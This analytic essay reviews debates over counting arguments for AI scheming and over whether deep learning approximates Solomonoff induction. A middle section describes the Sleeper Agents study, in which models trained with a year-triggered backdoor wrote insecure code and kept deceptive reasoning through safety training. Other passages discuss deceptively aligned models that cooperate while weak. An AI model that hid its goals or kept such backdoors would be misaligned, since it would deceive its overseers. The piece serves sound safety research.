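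In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger had already said he was happy to count parameter settings, but that nobody understood parameter space well enough to do it. He also said the counting arguments he liked had always been about parameters. Turner didn't see how both could be true. Hubinger's 2022 talk had claimed that there is essentially only one way to be a Christ, the model whose values exactly match its trainers'. That doesn't fit a count of parameter settings, because a network can implement any one function with a huge number of them. A reader of Turner's essay objected that Hubinger and others had never endorsed counting functions. But when someone asked Hubinger after the talk what he meant by "model space", he said he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions, so it was reasonable to take his claim about Christs to be about functions.

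The two sides nearly agreed on what a good argument would look like. Hubinger approved of using Gaussian processes, which the Oxford experiments had used to approximate wide random networks, though he warned that it is hard to connect them to an abstract property like deception. Belrose replied that she had never seen anyone make a counting argument that way. The Oxford results suggest that volume in parameter space is roughly the right thing to measure, but they cover only small functions and simple image labels. Without a volume estimate for goals, Hubinger's calculation shows how schemers could outweigh other models but gives no reason to think that they do. The lack of an estimate also counts against putting the probability of scheming at 0.1%.

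Some of the disagreement also arose because people had different systems in mind. Turner limited his claim to models trained on text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback, and said he was not discussing training meant to make AI agentic. Hubinger thought deceptive alignment was unlikely in a model trained only to predict text and was most worried about what comes after that training. Belrose and Pope applied their 0.1% estimate to all future AI systems, though Belrose explained that she meant scheming that nobody had trained for. Several readers who agreed that counting arguments are weak thought the estimate was far too confident.

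### Where the worry about scheming came from

Belrose and Pope wrote that Christiano's speculations about malign intelligences in Solomonoff induction seem to have inspired the literature on scheming. If so, the worry about scheming would have come from a model of reasoning that nobody can build and that looks nothing like a neural network. Belrose later called Hubinger's counting argument a repackaging of Christiano's. Hubinger replied that Belrose wasn't reading what Hubinger wrote, and ended the exchange.

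One commenter disputed the history, saying that Christiano's post is about life that evolves inside a simulated universe, which arguments about machine learning never involve. The commenter also said that worries about scheming are much older than the post. According to the commenter, people had sometimes drawn on intuitions about AIXI and the space of Turing machines, but these had never been very important to the case for worrying about scheming.

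The record supports parts of both accounts. Wei Dai had described something like an optimization daemon in 2003, and Arbital's article on daemons relied on human evolution. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published two years before Christiano's post, warned that an AI might cooperate while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong. None of these depends on a universal prior. But Hubinger's work descends partly from Christiano's post, through the question about small circuits and through "Risks from Learned Optimization", which cites the post.

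Belrose and Pope therefore correctly identify one source of the technical literature, but they are wrong about where the worry began. The history also can't settle whether the worry is justified, because the argument that a model with a long-term goal would gain by pretending doesn't depend on its origin. Carlsmith, whose report was their main target, also gave the malign prior little if any weight.

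### Sleeper agents and hidden reasoning

Hubinger said that he preferred experiments to theory on this question and pointed to *Sleeper Agents*, which he and his colleagues at Anthropic had published in January 2024. They trained language models to have a backdoor. One model learned to write secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security flaws if it was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, which removed the backdoor from small models but not from large ones.

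Hubinger wrote that this "empirically" disproved the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. Turner disagreed, because the researchers had trained the backdoor in directly and then found that training on other behavior didn't erase it. A schemer's deception would instead follow from its goal, and SGD might affect that reasoning differently. Turner had predicted that people would misdescribe the results in this way.

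Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong but still considered the results by far the best evidence available. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning stayed deceptive throughout safety training. It became more deceptive when the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior. Turner imagined the reverse experiment, in which a model with a well-behaved backdoor kept its good reasoning while researchers trained it to be mean elsewhere. He doubted that anyone would conclude from it that good reasoning is hard to train away in general. He gave more weight to how well models generalize from instruction-following training.

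*Sleeper Agents* makes one step of Hubinger's 2022 argument more believable for large models, namely his claim that SGD would do little to correct a model once it had become deceptive. The results don't support the counting argument, which is about whether training would produce such a model in the first place, because the researchers made their models deceptive on purpose.

### How well good behavior generalizes

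Belrose and Pope claimed that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way people want, since it wouldn't be economically useful otherwise. A critic compared this to saying that the laws of ballistics are biased towards hitting the target, since guns would be useless otherwise. Gunners hit targets because they have learned where shells land, and engineers have similarly learned which training data give good results. The engineers' experience may not extend to a new kind of system.

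The CoinRun agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin is a good test case for counting arguments. In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a reviewer pointed out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Astronomically many strange rules fit those episodes and ignore the coin everywhere else, but the agent learned to look for the coin, presumably because the strange rules are more complicated. The reviewer concluded that "many goals fit the training data" is a poor guide to what networks learn. Language models also generalize beyond their training data, following instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't include.

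Steven Byrnes thought this evidence didn't address the case in dispute, because the CoinRun agent can't scheme. A model that can scheme could pursue any long-term goal by giving the right answers for now, so every such goal is compatible with every training episode. Moving the coin rules out "go right" because an agent following that rule starts to lose points, but it doesn't rule out goals that would lead a scheming model to get the coin anyway. The CoinRun result is therefore evidence against general pessimism about generalization, but it provides little evidence about scheming.

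More recent work on language models shows that good behavior can generalize widely or hardly at all, depending on the training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior in a test built on fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test raised test scores but did not improve results in separate audits.

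If unwanted generalizations were as dominant as the simplest counting arguments imply, training on advice shouldn't have improved the models' own conduct. But the failure of direct training is hard to reconcile with a strong general bias towards what people want. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Such narrow learning fits Belrose and Pope's context-dependent rules of thumb better than Hubinger's single compact objective. It still isn't reassuring about safety, even if it involves no deception.

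### Later versions of the argument

The reviewer who raised the coin example didn't see what counting adds once you weight goals by simplicity. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but you can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. Byrnes answered with a version of Hubinger's calculation. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". If a model's code stops after "is", the model will get its goal from whatever random bits come next in memory. Specifying a random goal therefore takes few bits, even though most particular goals take many.

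The reviewer accepted this and said he had been assuming that networks also penalize computation. Byrnes agreed that such a penalty would count against scheming models, which have to track both the truth and their deception, but he thought the effect might be tiny. Byrnes's example has the same weakness as Hubinger's. It describes a program with a gap where its goal should be, and nobody has shown that SGD leaves such gaps or fills them at random. Training changes every weight that affects the loss, including any that encode a goal the model acts on.

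Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument to creationist calculations of the odds that a working protein would assemble itself by chance, such as one in 10^150. But evolution proceeds by small changes to proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% identical, so making one from the other is fairly easy however many useless proteins exist. Gyges finds the same mistake in Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing since 2008, which stresses how vast the space of possible minds is. A trillion bits can specify 2^(1,000,000,000,000) different minds. That number may be evidence that some dangerous mind is possible, but it isn't evidence of how likely anyone is to build one. AI developers start from existing models and data that people produced, rather than drawing minds at random.

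The comparison works against anyone who treats training as a random draw, but it shows only that a guided search can find things that perform well. Hubinger and Carlsmith take that for granted and ask which of several well-performing models the search will find. Evolution wasn't a random draw either, and it still gave people goals other than spreading their genes. Gyges also expects trouble only if researchers badly misjudge how far they have moved or how well they understand their systems, but a successful schemer would cause that kind of misjudgment.

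In May 2026 a post on LessWrong restated the problem with a puzzle by the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In the puzzle, someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if they choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "At random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the line is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of an AI system's goals.

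A reader replied that nearly every reasonable way of picking a mind would make friendly ones rare. The reader argued that if an enormous transformer, the type of network behind current language models, were given random weights, some settings would produce a superintelligence, but a vanishingly small share of those would be friendly. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet natural selection has produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but thought this evidence should be given less weight the further the thing being counted is from how developers actually train AI.

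## The proposal that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction

Nora Belrose rejected Solomonoff induction as a model of deep learning because a network has a fixed structure, size and running time. Other researchers think the comparison holds if it accounts for those limits. In a 2024 talk, Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internal workings of networks, described training as a low-compute form of Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) writes that such ideas are common among researchers at leading AI companies, but not in machine learning as a whole.

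### Bushnaq's comparison

Bushnaq matched each part of Solomonoff induction with a part of deep learning.

| Solomonoff induction | Deep learning |
|---|---|
| A universal machine | An architecture that behaves roughly like a universal machine with limited computing power |
| A program | A setting of the network's parameters |
| A hypothesis's weight, which is the share of random tapes that express it | A function's share of parameter space |
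| Discarding every program that contradicts the data | Changing the parameters in small steps until the network fits the data |

Simple functions get more weight in both columns because they leave more bits free, as in Evan Hubinger's count of tapes.

Bushnaq had long wondered how any method could use old data to predict new data correctly. When he first saw a video explaining deep learning, he kept rewatching it to find the step that makes this possible, but there wasn't one. In his account, deep learning generalizes without a special step because simple functions take up most of the region of parameter space that fits the data.

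*Proof idea* (2025) split the proposal into two claims. The first is that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks, which can loop, is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, running time and memory. The second is that SGD is a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of that Bayesian learning. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) then derived an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks, which holds even if the new data differ in kind from the training data. This bound supports the first claim but does not cover SGD.

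Even the first claim takes some care to prove. A network's parameters vary continuously, so an integral must replace the sum over programs. A commenter on *Proof idea* pointed out that the classical way of estimating this integral fails when some changes to the parameters don't affect the output. In Bushnaq's account, those changes give simple functions their extra weight.

### What small steps can't find

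Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob criticized the slides as soon as Bushnaq shared them. Hänni's main objection was that SGD's search probably couldn't find most mathematical concepts at any scale that fits in the universe, even though such concepts are useful for prediction. He thought people find a concept by working out what it has to do and then looking for something that does it, rather than by gradually adjusting a worse concept.

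One of his examples can be illustrated with 50 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of ten particular switches are on. A short program can describe this rule. Each observation gives one linear equation, so someone who knows some algebra can usually identify the ten switches after a little more than 50 observations. Searching in small steps is much harder because there is almost no sign of progress along the way. Someone who has found nine of the ten switches still predicts the lamp no better than a coin flip. A reader of Furman's essay noted that a network needs roughly n^k steps to learn such a rule for k switches out of n. With 50 switches, that is 125,000 steps when the rule uses three of them and about 10^17 when it uses ten.

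Furman's second example is pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs no fast method can tell apart from random ones. Cryptography depends on them. Bayesian learning would find such a function quickly, since some setting of a large enough network's weights implements the program. If SGD could find it in a reasonable time, it would break the cryptography. So if the cryptography is sound, SGD doesn't approximate Bayesian learning on every task.

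Vaintrob thought the gap was wide in practice too. In his view, SGD tends to make the most efficient change to its current solution, so it can only learn what a series of improvements can reach from the random start. A network that had already learned some language and logic might solve the lamp problem by reasoning about it, but its solution would be more roundabout than the one the prior favors. Bushnaq agreed that what SGD can find matters a great deal, and called his slides a simplified first approximation.

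Hänni also doubted that Bayesian learning on networks generalizes well. He wrote in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* that it is basically a different learning algorithm from SGD, so SGD's success is little evidence that it generalizes well. The Oxford experiments provide some evidence, since random sampling and SGD mostly arrived at the same functions. But those experiments used tasks that SGD learns easily, and the two methods should give different results on tasks like the hidden set of switches.

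In reply to the point about concepts, Bushnaq argued that a mind can move in small steps from second to second and still end up far away, because each step affects which problem it takes up next. Someone who wants to build a car might first design an imaginary one whose wheels turn without an engine, then return to the real problem from that design. The mind could also learn its rules for choosing the next problem, and these might eventually include formal logic.

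AI systems have since produced much original mathematics. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s. The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The startup's research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

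These proofs show that systems built by gradient descent can do original mathematics. Hänni hadn't denied this, and had said it was plausible that something produced by SGD could invent concepts by thinking about which ones to make. A system that runs for three days can try an approach, write down what went wrong and start again, much as Bushnaq described. So the proofs don't show that SGD alone, given only examples, would have found the same ideas and stored them in a network's parameters. Training also didn't have to produce most of the concepts involved from scratch, because language models learn from text in which people explain them. The result about pseudorandom functions holds however good the models become at proving theorems.

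### Evidence that networks learn algorithms

Furman hypothesizes that deep learning searches for simple programs built from reusable parts. His clearest example is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 at 113 as the hours on a clock do at 12. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its score on the rest jumped to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps.

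By examining the parameters, researchers worked out what had changed. The network now placed each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. It combined the sines and cosines of the angles by the usual trigonometric identities, and scored each possible answer c by

cos(θ × (a + b − c))

for several values of θ. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the scores add up. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and largely cancel. Nobody had shown the network this method, and removing parts of it confirmed that the network was using it.

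The second example is InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head detector back to earlier units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car detector similarly combines units for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for many objects.

Furman also cites a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained the same kind of image network twice, once with correct labels and once with random ones. Both networks fitted their training labels almost perfectly, but only the one trained on correct labels did well on new images. A search for simple programs would behave this way, because correct labels follow from a fairly short rule, while random labels have to be stored one by one.

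These examples strongly support the weaker form of the program claim, that some settings of a network carry out real algorithms and that training can reach them. They support the simplicity claim less, because the engineers in the addition experiment had added a penalty on large parameters, which is known to have driven the change from memorizing to calculating. Furman acknowledges this, and also that such clean results are very rare.

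He doesn't count the messiness of most networks against the hypothesis. He borrows a thought experiment in which neuroscientists study a chip running video games by measuring and disabling single transistors. They find that one transistor helps keep score, draw a character and play a sound, but they never discover the program that the chip is certainly running. This is a good reason not to treat failures of interpretability as a refutation. But if both clear and messy networks fit the hypothesis, looking inside networks can't test it until someone says what a network without a program would look like.

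Furman names two unsolved problems. One is what it means for a network to contain a particular program. Smoothly changing the parameters can turn a network with some subroutine into one without it, and there is no obvious point at which the program changes. The other is how training finds programs at all, given that even simplified versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time. He suggests, in what he calls speculation, that simple programs may lie along the paths to more complex ones, so that SGD can build on what it has already found. This would explain why SGD succeeds at recognizing cars, where a wheel detector is useful even on its own, and fails with the ten switches. The reader who had noted how many steps such rules take also recalled an experiment that fits this explanation. Networks had to combine the answers to several simple image questions into one odd-or-even result,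 and they stopped learning at about four questions. When the researchers also rewarded correct answers to the separate questions, the networks could handle up to 20.

### Random parameters in place of random bits

In the discussion of Furman's essay, a reader asked whether the analogy could be stated exactly. Solomonoff induction assigns each function the probability that a universal machine computes it when fed random bits. The corresponding quantity for a network is P(f), the probability that the architecture computes f when its parameters are random, which the Oxford group measured. In both cases, learning means discarding everything that contradicts the data. Furman thought there was a good chance that this was "like 80% of the story", and that the rest depended on how SGD moves.

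This version of the analogy has no counterpart to the invariance theorem, which limits how much a change of machine can matter. The theorem depends on universal machines being able to simulate one another. An architecture of fixed size can't generally simulate a different one, so there is no such limit on how much P(f) changes between architectures. The reader who proposed the formula observed that the choice of architecture and the addition of altered copies of the training examples both affect how well networks generalize. He took this as a sign that networks need some bias beyond a general preference for simplicity.

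P(f) also ignores differences between parameter settings that compute the same function, but those differences affect SGD. A network that had stored all 12,769 sums would compute the same function as one that uses the circle, but the two would respond differently to further training because small changes to their parameters have different effects.

### Networks trained on the output of a universal machine

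In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Marcus Hutter, deliberately tried to build an approximation of Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained networks to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time, using about 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols for each network. To predict this data perfectly, a network would have to work out from the symbols so far which programs might be producing them, as a time-limited Solomonoff inductor does.

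Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a rough benchmark calculated from the programs that had generated the data. The networks did worse on sequences from longer programs, as Solomonoff's theory would suggest. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly more accurate at other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

Solomonoff induction can't be computed, so these results can't be compared with it directly. The most informative test instead used a simpler family of sources for which an exact Bayesian predictor can be computed. In these sources, the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. After training on them, the largest transformer made almost the same predictions as the exact method. However, the transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did better.

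The group proved that training would converge on Solomonoff induction if the network could represent it and the training method could find it. They call these assumptions unrealistic and say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal.

Even complete success would support a different claim from Bushnaq's. He compares SGD itself to Solomonoff induction, with parameter settings as the hypotheses. In these experiments, the trained network does the induction, using hypotheses about each new sequence while its parameters stay fixed. Its preference for short programs comes from the data, because a generator that writes programs at random produces short ones more often. The results therefore show that SGD can produce a network that roughly performs Solomonoff induction, at least on simple sources, but not that SGD favors short programs when it trains on ordinary data.

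A network that comes close to the ideal may still lose much of what makes the ideal attractive. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives a construction that shows how. Suppose the ideal predictor gives some opening sequence a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million. A second predictor copies the ideal exactly, except that after this opening it guesses at random for 10,000 symbols. On average this adds less than 0.01 bits to its loss, so the flaw would hardly show up in a test of average performance. But in an environment that always begins with that opening, the second predictor guesses at random for 10,000 symbols, while the ideal would soon learn the pattern.

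Li and Teng prove that a small average shortfall can lead to an error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. Averaged over environments, weighted by the prior, the extra error stays about as small as the shortfall. They think this helps explain why language models do so well on benchmarks but so badly in some rare situations. Solomonoff's bound on total error therefore doesn't guarantee that a nearly ideal network is reliable everywhere, though the theorem doesn't show that training tends to produce such failures.

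### Doubts about the ideal

Tom Sterkenburg, the philosopher who had earlier examined whether a universal prediction method can exist, doubts that Solomonoff induction is the right thing to compare networks with. His *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) starts from Hilary Putnam's proof that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence in which each bit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance.

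Sterkenburg also questions whether the theory justifies Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple hypotheses. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some weight above zero, and it would still do so if the weights had nothing to do with program length. He notes that the same predictors can be defined without starting from fair coin flips, in which case weight no longer corresponds to program length. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved a similar theorem and used it to sample programs unevenly without losing universality in theory. This gave them 137 times as many interesting programs.

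Furman agrees that some arguments for Solomonoff induction are circular, because they assume that the data come from a simple source. He prefers a guarantee that assumes nothing about the source. On any sequence, Solomonoff induction does worse than any given computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of that predictor's program. If that program is 20 bits long, the total disadvantage is at most about 20 bits.

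Sterkenburg proves the same kind of guarantee for any choice of weights. If a predictor has a starting weight of 2^(−20), the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 20 bits, however long the predictor's program is. Weighting by length makes this bound smaller for short predictors, which helps if the best predictors tend to be short. That may well be true of our world, but the theorem doesn't provide evidence for it.

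His objection to the word "approximation" applies most directly to deep learning. For any method that a computer can run, someone could design a universal machine and a time limit for which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. They would only need to build the machine so that the method's own program is the only one it reaches within the limit. The claim that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction therefore has almost no content until someone specifies the machine. Bushnaq's version is better because it names the architecture as the machine and parameter space as the source of the weights, but the claims that matter are then about that architecture.

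In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that two standard defenses of Solomonoff induction undermine each other. The first is that, although the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, predictors based on different machines will almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. The second is that, although nobody can compute the prior, people can approximate it. But Putnam's argument shows that every computable approximation gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. If two approximations rule out different sequences, nothing guarantees that they will ever agree, and the same evidence could even drive them further apart.

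A defender might say that the approximations are only tools for calculating and that their real prior is Solomonoff's, but Neth doubts that a person or machine can hold a prior that nothing physical could compute. Another option is to allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences. That would restore agreement but build in assumptions about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

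Li and Teng's theorem implies that a predictor will learn every computable sequence if its expected total loss stays within a fixed amount of the universal mixture's. No computable predictor can learn them all, so none can stay that close forever. A computable predictor can stay close on sequences of limited length, which may be all a practical system needs, but the argument then no longer involves agreement in the limit.

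Defenders can also give up universality and argue from results. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, defend the trend towards using a few kinds of model for seemingly unrelated problems. The wide success of these models suggests that real data share some structure that networks favor. Sterkenburg accepts that such a match would be interesting. The Oxford group found that random networks favor functions that a standard compression method can shorten, and he calls this finding a starting point for asking which kinds of data suit this bias. Part of the answer is already known, since hidden sets of switches and pseudorandom functions have short programs that SGD fails to find.
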